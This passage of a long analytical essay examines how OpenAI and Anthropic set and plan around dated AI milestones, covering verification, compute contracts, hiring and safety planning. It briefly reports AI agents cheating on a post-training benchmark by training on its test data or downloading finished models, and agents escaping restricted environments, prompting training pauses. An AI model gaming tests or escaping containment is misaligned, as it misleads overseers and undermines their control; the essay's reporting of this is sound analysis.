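(n + 1) / (n + 2)

METR's trend had held for six years, which gives it a 7/8 chance of holding for another year. The chance of a break within two years is then about 22%, and if half of all breaks are upward, the chance of unexpectedly fast progress is about 11%. The reader treated this as an upper limit, since progress could beat the trend without producing powerful AI. The forecast also covered less than a year and a half, which lowers the figure to about 9%. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that Greenblatt's estimate wasn't unreasonably low for someone who trusted the trend.

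Other replies discussed what Anthropic really believed. One reader noted that Anthropic expected a gigawatt of Google's AI chips in late 2026, which would leave some time to use them before early 2027. Another suspected that the date was an old company line that nobody had withdrawn. A third pointed to a report that Anthropic projected revenue of $70 billion for 2028, which seemed too low for a company with a "country of geniuses". Someone answered that no company could include such an event in an earnings forecast. If so, outsiders can learn little about a lab's expectations from its financial projections, and depend even more on the lab to define its milestones clearly.

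### Who decides

OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its research intern goal, and announced that it had "according to our measurements". A company has the best evidence because it holds the unreleased models and the records of what its agents did, and it employs the people who know whether the work was good. It also has the most to gain from announcing success, and is most tempted to do so when it can choose both the definition and the measurements after seeing the results. Greenblatt's test has the same weakness, because the people who could most easily tell whether AI had automated AI research would work for the companies concerned.

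An outside group such as METR can give every company's models the same tasks and publish its method. But its tests may cover less than the milestone does, as METR's do when the milestone involves projects that take weeks or months. Outsiders also need access to unreleased models, since a lab might use powerful AI internally for some time before releasing it. Anthropic let METR investigate from the inside, but a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse.

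Business partners can specify in their contract who decides whether AGI has been reached. The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement on the day of the livestream, and in a partnership of that size a lot of money could depend on how AGI is defined. If one partner's payments to the other ended when AGI arrived, for example, the partner making the payments would want to declare AGI early, and the other would want to delay the declaration. An independent panel could settle the dispute, and the contract could require the lab to show the panel the evidence.

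Such a panel would have more power than an outside tester, but it could only apply the definition in the contract. If that definition were only "AI that matches people across most intellectual work", the panel would have to set its own standard. It might also meet in private, and it would be ruling for the two companies that appointed it, which may need a different question answered than the public does.

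### What a judgeable milestone would need

Testing whether "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" has been achieved requires specifying the tasks, the success rate, the permitted human help, the cost and who decides. The rules in the right column of this table are illustrations, and OpenAI has proposed none of them.

| Element | OpenAI's wording by September 2026 | A rule that someone could check |
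|---|---|---|
| Task set | Progress on deep learning and alignment | 20 projects that would each take a skilled researcher about three months |
| Success rate | None given | At least 16 of the 20 projects succeed |
| Human help | "Under human supervision" | A written goal, then at most two hours spent answering the system's questions |
| Cost | None given | No more than it would cost to have people do the projects |
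| Judge | OpenAI itself, in the case of the intern | Outside researchers who don't know whether a person or a system did the work |

The judges should pick the projects from OpenAI's real research plans after the system is finished, so that nobody can train the system on them or choose projects that suit it. Their definition of success should include good research showing that a promising idea doesn't work. Many good projects end this way, and a test that counted them as failures would reward a system for exaggerating its results.

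Twenty projects would give only a rough measurement. If the system succeeded in 16, its true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 100 projects and the same 80% score, the plausible range would be 71% to 87%. But having people do the same projects for comparison would then take 25 researcher-years instead of five.

The rule on how much human help is allowed probably matters most. A researcher who corrects the plan every morning turns a three-month project into a series of one-day tasks, which an intern could do. Counting interventions isn't enough, because a single sentence from an expert can prevent a month of wasted work. Limiting the time people can spend answering the system's questions is also imperfect, but it would at least stop them from running the project themselves.

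Without a limit on cost, a system that needed an entire data centre for each project could count as reaching the milestone, even though it would hardly change the pace of OpenAI's research. In August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage were already each using more than $7,000 of agent computing a day at customer prices. At that rate, a project of 60 working days would cost over $420,000.

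Outside judges would need to see unpublished methods, which OpenAI has good commercial reasons to protect, so it would probably insist on confidentiality. The judges could still publish the rules and the score. OpenAI says it wants the field to move towards shared standards of measurement, and it could propose some for its own milestone now instead of waiting until early 2028, when it will already know which standards its system can meet.

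## Ordering compute and raising money against the date

A lab has to order computing capacity, or compute, a year or two in advance, though it can leave the definition of a milestone vague until the date is close. It must then pay a largely fixed bill out of revenue that depends on how good its models have become and how many people want them. A one-year error in hiring or research planning is expensive, but the same error in ordering compute could bankrupt the company.

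Anthropic's costs are harder to cut than its revenue is to lose. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, and that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic can't cut its spending with suppliers as freely. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it says in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

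### Amodei's case against buying for the early date

Amodei explained the danger to Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current pace extended over a year) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order compute worth $1 trillion a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027.

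Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a lab spent all its expected revenue on compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save it. The lab would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. The example is extreme because the lab keeps no margin for error. Any sensible lab would order less compute, but it is difficult to decide how much less.

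He applied the same reasoning to powerful AI. Asked why Anthropic hadn't ordered $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, he replied that the world couldn't produce that much, and that a buyer would go bankrupt if powerful AI came in mid-2028 instead. In the same conversation he called his date of 2026 or perhaps 2027 a "hunch" and said he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. An error of that size would therefore be enough to bankrupt a lab that ordered compute on that scale based on his forecast.

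A lab could correctly predict when powerful AI will arrive and still not know when the revenue will follow, because customers need time to adopt a technology. Amodei pointed out that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. A lab that had ordered trillions of dollars of compute for 2028 would be unable to pay for it, even though powerful AI had arrived when the lab expected.

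Patel objected that a lab expecting powerful AI within one to three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, and that Anthropic didn't seem to be building towards that. Amodei answered by estimating that the whole industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this was tripling each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry as a whole could therefore be building for powerful AI while each lab bought less compute than its own forecast would justify.

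Patel's better objection was that a lab would gain from buying $1 trillion of compute if its competitor did. Amodei agreed that it would gain something, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also argued that extra training compute brings diminishing returns. Raising the share of compute used for research from 50% to 70% would give a lab only 1.4 times as much for training, and the lab might do better to spend the money on engineers or on serving customers.

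### A worked example

Suppose a lab has revenue of 10 this year and expects it to grow tenfold each year, to 100 in year one and 1,000 in year two. It signs a contract to pay 500 for compute in year two. If the growth comes a year late, the lab will have revenue of 100 in year two and owe 500.

The table compares this order with a more cautious one of 100. It uses two simplifications from an illustration Amodei gave Patel: half of a lab's compute serves customers, and each dollar spent serving them supports three dollars of revenue. An order of 500 can support revenue of 750, and an order of 100 can support 150. For simplicity, the lab in the table has no other costs.

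| Customer demand in year two | Lab orders 500 | Lab orders 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as expected | Revenue 750, surplus 250 | Revenue 150, surplus 50 |
| 250, because growth is fivefold | Revenue 250, shortfall 250 | Revenue 150, surplus 50 |
| 100, because growth is a year late | Revenue 100, shortfall 400 | Revenue 100, breaks even |

If growth is on time, the large order earns 200 more than the small one. If growth is a year late, the large order loses 400 more. If these are the only two possibilities, the large order does better on average only when the lab is more than two-thirds sure of its date. The 60% chance that Clark gave for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 would not be enough. A lab should want to be even more than two-thirds sure, because it can't make up the loss on later orders if the first one bankrupts it.

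In the late case, the lab needs only about 33 of its 500 to serve its customers, and its researchers could use the spare capacity. According to Amodei, a lab that overestimates demand makes a loss but trains stronger models, while a lab that underestimates it makes a profit and has less compute for research. Weak sales could therefore bring a research milestone forward if the lab had enough cash to keep paying for the machines.

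### When demand came early

Anthropic made the opposite mistake in early 2026. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that first-quarter growth was about 80-fold when annualised. Revenue had roughly tripled in three months, and four such quarters in a row would multiply it by about 80. He didn't expect that pace to continue.

Anthropic couldn't build data centres quickly enough to meet this demand, so it rented existing ones. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a total of nearly $45 billion. The figure in Anthropic's draft prospectus was up to $84.5 billion by late September, and up to $120.5 billion in the public version of 26 October.

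Underestimating demand also costs money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic says in the prospectus that compute bought at short notice "typically carries a higher cost per unit" and that customers wanted more than the company could supply. But Anthropic could easily survive this mistake. Each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025, and the company made its first quarterly operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

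Growth then slowed. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year. This is slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would bankrupt a lab that had bought enough compute for tenfold growth.

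Anthropic was in no such danger, partly because it was still ahead of its plan for the year. Its annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, whereas tenfold growth over the year from $10 billion in January would have given about $68 billion by then. Still, the annualised growth rate fell from 80-fold to less than fivefold within two quarters, so a buyer ordering compute for 2028 can't learn much from a single quarter's growth rate.

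### What the two companies have promised to pay

In October 2025, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on compute, roughly 70 times the $20 billion in annualised revenue it expected at year-end. It forecast an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). Altman had said revenue would be in the hundreds of billions by 2030. OpenAI's automated AI researcher is due in March 2028, so the company evidently didn't expect the milestone to pay for itself that year.

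OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly. In October 2026 it told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so outsiders can't read its contracts in a prospectus or tell how much of the $1.4 trillion it must pay whatever happens. It also expects partners to share some of the cost, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX due to help pay for Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme.

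Anthropic had to disclose much more before it sold shares to the public. The table lists the main agreements in its October prospectus, as Tom's Hardware summarised them. TPUs are AI chips designed by Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only after a default |
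| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
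| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after a breach or missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda fails to deliver |

The published totals vary because they include different things. The September draft gave at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion in the public prospectus, including sums that depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Anthropic left the total blank until 2 November, when it gave $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price.

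On 10 November Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Payments continue until 2045, and only $70.7 billion, about 8%, is due by the end of September 2027. That is less than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, so the company could pay that year's bill even if revenue stopped growing, although it would need its reserves to cover much of its other spending. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

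A year's delay therefore wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, but several years of weak growth might. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending. Anthropic reportedly forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Reaching that from October's pace requires growth of roughly 70% a year, which is very fast for a large company but far slower than tenfold.

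### Whether the orders depend on powerful AI

Most of the public evidence suggests that Anthropic ordered compute to meet demand for its products. Amodei told Patel that the curve he looks at when buying data centres is revenue. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity arriving by the end of 2026. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the purpose was to meet "exponentially growing demand", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The capacity would arrive just as Anthropic's window for powerful AI opened, but Rao didn't give that as a reason.

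The timing of the orders also fits this explanation. To have compute ready for powerful AI in early 2027, Anthropic needed to order most of it in 2025 or very early in 2026. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding the Broadcom leases, were about $55 billion at the end of 2025. They rose to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, during the surge in revenue. Anthropic has since signed for about $245 billion more, a figure that includes leases. Some of its TPUs will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

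But customers use only a small part of the compute that their payments help to justify. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

Anthropic's revenue also depends on continued research progress. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic's models stopped improving, its customers could move to a competitor within months, but its payments to Google and Amazon would continue for years. The contracts are therefore a bet on steady improvement, and they could pay off whether or not powerful AI arrives in a particular year.

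Building powerful AI on time would not guarantee the revenue either. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best proprietary ones. Prices for processing text with AI have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar, an investment research company. A lab could reach its milestone on schedule and still have little time to charge a high price before cheaper versions appeared.

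Anthropic has used an early date for powerful AI when advising the government and a more cautious assumption when buying compute. The two positions are consistent because buying compute too early could bankrupt a lab, while preparing safeguards too early only wastes some money. Outsiders therefore can't conclude that Anthropic doesn't believe its forecast just because it buys less compute than the forecast implies.

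### Hedging a wrong date

Most of the exit rights in Anthropic's contracts protect it if suppliers are late, but not if customer demand falls short. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building in time.

The SpaceXAI agreements are the main exception. Once their initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, those three months would cost about $9.3 billion, compared with the $120.5 billion maximum. But SpaceXAI can also leave, and because it develops its own Grok models, it might want the machines back when demand for compute is highest and Anthropic needs them most.

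Staged delivery gives a lab some protection if demand comes late, because a lab that receives its capacity over five years doesn't have to pay for all of it in the first. A long contract also helps, because the compute is still there when late customers arrive. But the lab may be paying for old chips long after better ones are available, and may struggle to find anyone else to rent them. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said this risk is higher for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use TPUs.

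Suppliers have taken on part of the risk. Banks and the investment company Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment, which Anthropic will lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover some of the loss when the equipment is sold, up to about $43 billion. Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion of the lease payments in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

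If Anthropic's revenue fails to meet agreed conditions, the interest rate on those notes rises from 9% to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $118 of shares for every $100 of debt. The notes let Anthropic postpone paying cash, but they make borrowing more expensive when it would most need to borrow.

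Selling shares is safer for the lab, since shareholders can't demand their money back when a forecast proves wrong. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about $2 billion of which went to its co-founders for their own shares. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Anthropic said it intended to invest some of the money in compute.

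The buyers in the private sale also supply Anthropic, so if demand for AI disappointed, they would lose sales while the shares they bought fell in value. They might then be less able to offer Anthropic better terms. Some of its compute providers also depend on borrowed money, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that if this financing becomes unavailable, its capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A lab can therefore predict the date correctly and have enough customers, but still lack the machines because a provider's lenders lost confidence.

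Investors' opinions can also change faster than a lab can build a data centre. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. The offering still succeeded, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, and Anthropic now has money to keep operating if powerful AI is late. If it had waited until its forecast date had passed without powerful AI arriving, it would have had to raise money on a new forecast just after the last one had failed.

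## Setting research priorities and hiring by the date

A lab's compute contracts last for years, but its leaders can redirect its researchers within weeks. OpenAI announced new priorities at least twice in the five months after it published its dates. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* reports that in December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo urging them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In March 2026 the company said it was refocusing its research on the automated researcher. Only the March announcement was obviously connected to the dates.

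### OpenAI's "North Star"

OpenAI told Heaven that the automated researcher was its "North Star" for the next few years. The goal would bring together its work on agents, on reasoning models (which work through problems in steps before answering) and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Pachocki, who sets the company's long-term research goals, said OpenAI was getting close to models that could work "indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do". He imagined the result as a whole research lab in a data centre.

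This is the clearest public evidence of a lab organising its research around a dated milestone. But it comes from the executive responsible for the plan, and a lab can announce a priority without committing resources to it. Stronger evidence would be a project that lost people or computing power because it couldn't help by 2028.

OpenAI did move resources away from some research that winter, but apparently for another reason. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) attributes the shift to competition from Google and Anthropic. It cites ten current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Senior staff, including a vice-president of research, left over the change.

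The departures are therefore poor evidence that the milestone narrowed OpenAI's research. The two priorities also overlap, because OpenAI's agents and ChatGPT both run on large language models and a better model helps with both. Experimental work on a different kind of AI might help with neither for several years. A researcher doing that work could have lost resources under either priority, and outsiders would struggle to tell which one was the cause.

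Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes the causes even harder to separate. Pachocki told Heaven that Codex could be seen as a very early version of the AI researcher. Because OpenAI also sells Codex, the same improvement can bring in revenue and advance the research target. Doug Downey, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI with no connection to OpenAI, thought interest in AI that can do longer research tasks came largely from the success of coding agents. If he is right, OpenAI would probably have attempted something similar without setting a date.

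OpenAI also wanted to automate AI research before it set a date for doing so. When it announced its milestones, The Information wrote that automated AI research had been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI for quite a while. Setting a date may have changed how many people worked on it and how urgently, but outsiders can't measure that from what OpenAI has published.

### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

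Anthropic is pursuing much the same capability without a target date. A timeline in its *When AI builds itself* shows how its own work has changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code and documents themselves. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used AI agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last step, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and dates only as "20XX?", agents become capable enough to build and train models themselves.

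Thezvi reads the company's prospectus as treating this undated step as essential to keeping up with its rivals. The Information reported in July 2026 that many researchers believe other labs will struggle to catch the first one to reach this point, because each model would speed up work on the next. Even a lead of a few months would matter to Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

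Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so a warning in one is weaker evidence of a priority than a budget is. Anthropic's budget supports the same conclusion, since about two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Investors who wanted less research and higher profits would find it hard to change this, because the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

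In May 2026, the company's Anthropic Institute published a research agenda that included the study of AI speeding up AI development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the agenda in the same week as Clark's forecast for the end of 2028. The forecast may have made the subject seem more urgent, but Anthropic also said it was already seeing early signs of this speedup, which would be reason enough to study it.

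Anthropic's researchers have changed how they work about as visibly as OpenAI's. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). "Led" here means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

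The similarity suggests that better models and competition would have moved much of this work to agents whether or not a lab had set a date. But this compares only two companies, and Anthropic's managers may also have planned around a date. The company had told the government to expect powerful AI by early 2027, though its managers never made that forecast a target.

### Hiring before the date

A lab that believes in its date needs researchers to help it reach the milestone, but may need fewer afterward. If a new researcher takes six months to become productive, someone who joined OpenAI in September 2027 would be ready in March 2028, just when the company expects to have its automated researcher. A lab that trusted the date would do most of its hiring well before then.

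OpenAI announced a hiring slowdown much earlier. At a livestreamed town hall on 26 January 2026, someone asked Altman whether AI had changed how the company hired. He said, "We are planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). He expected the company to keep adding staff but to do much more with fewer people. The plan was based on expected automation, but Altman explained it by higher productivity in general and didn't connect it with the research intern due that September.

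Tangermann attributed the slowdown to money, linking it to the "code red" memo and OpenAI's search for revenue. Both explanations could be true. A company that needs to control its costs would also rather tell investors that its technology makes employees more productive than that it can't afford to hire. Hiring figures by job type would help to distinguish the two explanations. If automation was the main reason, hiring should have slowed most for work that agents already do well, such as monitoring training runs. A shortage of money would probably have slowed hiring more evenly.

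By the summer, OpenAI was spending heavily on agents as well as people. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the International Conference on Machine Learning in July that the cost of its researchers' Codex use would soon match the cost of hiring them, according to The Information. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices, up from about $1,500 in September. At the October rate, 250 working days would come to $600,000 for the median researcher and $5.75 million for one at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day. OpenAI probably pays less than customer prices to run the agents, but if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, it gave up that revenue.

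Researchers also began to spend their time differently. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the internal channels where researchers asked colleagues for help had gone quiet, and that one team had stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

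The quiet channels might eventually affect hiring too. New researchers learn a lot by asking experienced colleagues why an experiment failed. If they ask an agent instead, they may produce results sooner but take longer to develop judgement. OpenAI hasn't reported such an effect, and it could take years to appear.

For now, judgement is the main thing OpenAI still needs from its researchers. The company asked the people who worked on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, where the central ideas had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, and in safety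 monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued at the July conference that researchers would spend more time on creative hypotheses and less on running experiments. That would favour hiring people with original ideas over people who are mainly good at carrying out someone else's. But Infobae reported that one of the OpenAI researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. A lab might reasonably hire people for their ideas this year and still hesitate to base a five-year staffing plan on that advantage.

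The prospect of automated research also creates some jobs. LeoDex's *Anthropic warns AI agents could soon improve themselves without human intervention* mentions an OpenAI opening for a researcher to work on preparedness for recursive self-improvement. A lab that expected this in 2032 would also have good reason to fill such a post, so the opening is weak evidence of the 2028 date's effect on hiring.

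A lab can survive hiring mistakes more easily than mistakes in ordering compute, partly because staff probably cost less. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or about $1.7 million for each of the roughly 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. Unless average pay is more than about $3.4 million a year, it spends more on compute than on staff. It can also slow its hiring within a few months if automation arrives early.

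### What researchers would give up for their agents

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a survey that asked research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT reports 101 respondents.

The answers imply a rough estimate of how much agents help. If a team would be equally productive after losing a share s of its people but keeping its agents, and if output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply each person's output by

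m = 1 / (1 − s)

At 40%, m is about 1.67, so a team of six with agents would produce as much as a team of ten without them. Extra people usually add less as a team grows, which makes the implied gain smaller. For example, if output rises only with the square root of headcount, agents multiply output by about 1.29. The answer about compute implies a multiplier of 1.43 if output is proportional to compute.

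These gains are much smaller than some researchers claim. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone who believed that agents sped up a whole team this much should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues to keep the agents. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, code that takes an hour to write instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run.

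METR's own estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That can't be compared directly with a gain in productivity, since progress also depends on compute and data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate also requires some trust. Even so, a manager who planned staffing around a twelvefold gain would probably cut far too many people.

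OpenAI's question is better than a simple poll because respondents have to consider what they would lose. But they didn't have to act on their answers, whereas a manager who actually removed 40% of a team would have to choose who left, reassign their work and deal with the effect on everyone else. The question also covers only three months, and a team can postpone training new people or starting a long project for that long, but not indefinitely. Suddenly losing agents would also be unusually disruptive for researchers who had just reorganised their work around them, so their answers may overstate how much a team would lose once it had time to adapt.

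The survey doesn't show whether OpenAI should hire fewer people, either. If agents make each researcher 1.67 times as productive, they could do the same for the next hire, which is a reason to hire more. This holds as long as there are enough good ideas and compute for the extra person to use. If compute is already scarce, a new researcher mostly takes it from colleagues, and the case for hiring is much weaker.

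Another question in the November report was closer to a choice between a person and a machine. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is strong support for the new model, but no lab has to make this choice, because a newly hired engineer would use the same up-to-date agents as everyone else. The engineer and the model would also cost different amounts. OpenAI was still hiring people for safety research that year.

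### How a deadline changes what people work on

OpenAI's leaders have presented the dates as a way to organise work, while warning that the company might miss them. Staff could reasonably take March 2028 as a serious aim but not a promise. The December memo was more urgent and concerned ChatGPT, which was already competing for customers. An employee who had to choose that winter would probably have put ChatGPT ahead of the 2028 goal.

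Researchers also hear dates from outside their own companies. Ben Rank, who helped develop a test of how well AI can post-train other models, told The Information in July that he expected AI to match human researchers at this work by December. The publication found anxiety at the conference about what would be left for people to do. Such expectations could influence which subjects researchers choose and whether they accept a job as much as any date from their own management.

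Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people generally perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told only to do their best, provided that they are committed to the goal and receive feedback. OpenAI's milestones are difficult and have exact dates, but their content is much less specific. An engineer can work towards an agent that completes tasks of a few days and test it along the way, but it's harder to plan daily work towards automating a "significant fraction" of research.

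Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that goals can also do harm, because people may neglect whatever a goal leaves out or cut corners to reach it. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that the failures they described came from badly chosen goals rather than from goal-setting itself. This makes the choice of goal important for a lab. Neither side studied companies trying to automate their own research, so their findings suggest which problems to look for at OpenAI but can't show that those problems occurred there.

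A deadline can lead managers to favor short-term projects even when everyone is honest. Suppose a manager in March 2026 can fund one of two projects. One has a 60% chance of making agents better at repairing failed experiments within six months. The other has a 20% chance of producing a new training method in three years, worth ten times as much. If the improvement to agents is worth 1, the projects have expected values of 0.6 and 2. But the training method would arrive in March 2029, so a manager judged on results by the March 2028 milestone would fund the improvement to agents.

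If a lab expects an automated researcher in March 2028, putting off work on a new training method may be the right decision, provided the date is right. The automated researcher might develop the method sooner than people could have. But if it doesn't arrive until 2030, the lab will have spent years without a method that might have helped to build the automated researcher. A lab can limit this risk by reserving some people and compute for work that doesn't depend on the date.

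A distant date can also protect research from more immediate demands. OpenAI announced its March 2028 date 29 months ahead, a long time for a company under pressure to improve a product. A research manager asked to lend people to ChatGPT could cite the date as a reason to refuse. But experimental work at OpenAI lost resources that winter anyway, so the date either gave that work little protection or was never meant to cover it.

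Corner-cutting is harder to observe from outside, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's researchers did it to meet the September date. Their use of agents adds to the risk, because AI systems also cut corners. In the test that Rank helped to develop, models had to improve four open-source models. Some cheated by training those models on the test used to judge them, or by downloading models that someone else had already trained. A researcher who runs 16 agents at once has little time to catch such cheating in each one. OpenAI's researchers said that agents also produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before using it on a larger scale, and a team behind schedule may be tempted to shorten that review.

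## Planning safety work and pauses around the date

OpenAI has published a date for its automated researcher, but not for the safety work that would have to come first. Anthropic only forecasts when powerful AI will arrive, but in 2026 it set deadlines, exact to the day, for about a dozen safety projects. OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It paused training twice in 2026, after its agents got out of their restricted environments.

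### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the safety of AI far more intelligent than people. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024), the company disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leader, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quit. Later that month, OpenAI said it had begun training its next flagship model and that a new safety committee would oversee the work. Altman and three other board members would lead the committee, which would report to the remaining three board members.

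Disbanding a team doesn't prove that its research stopped, because researchers can continue the work elsewhere in the company. But a safety programme that needs several years is hard to keep on schedule once nobody is responsible for finishing it.

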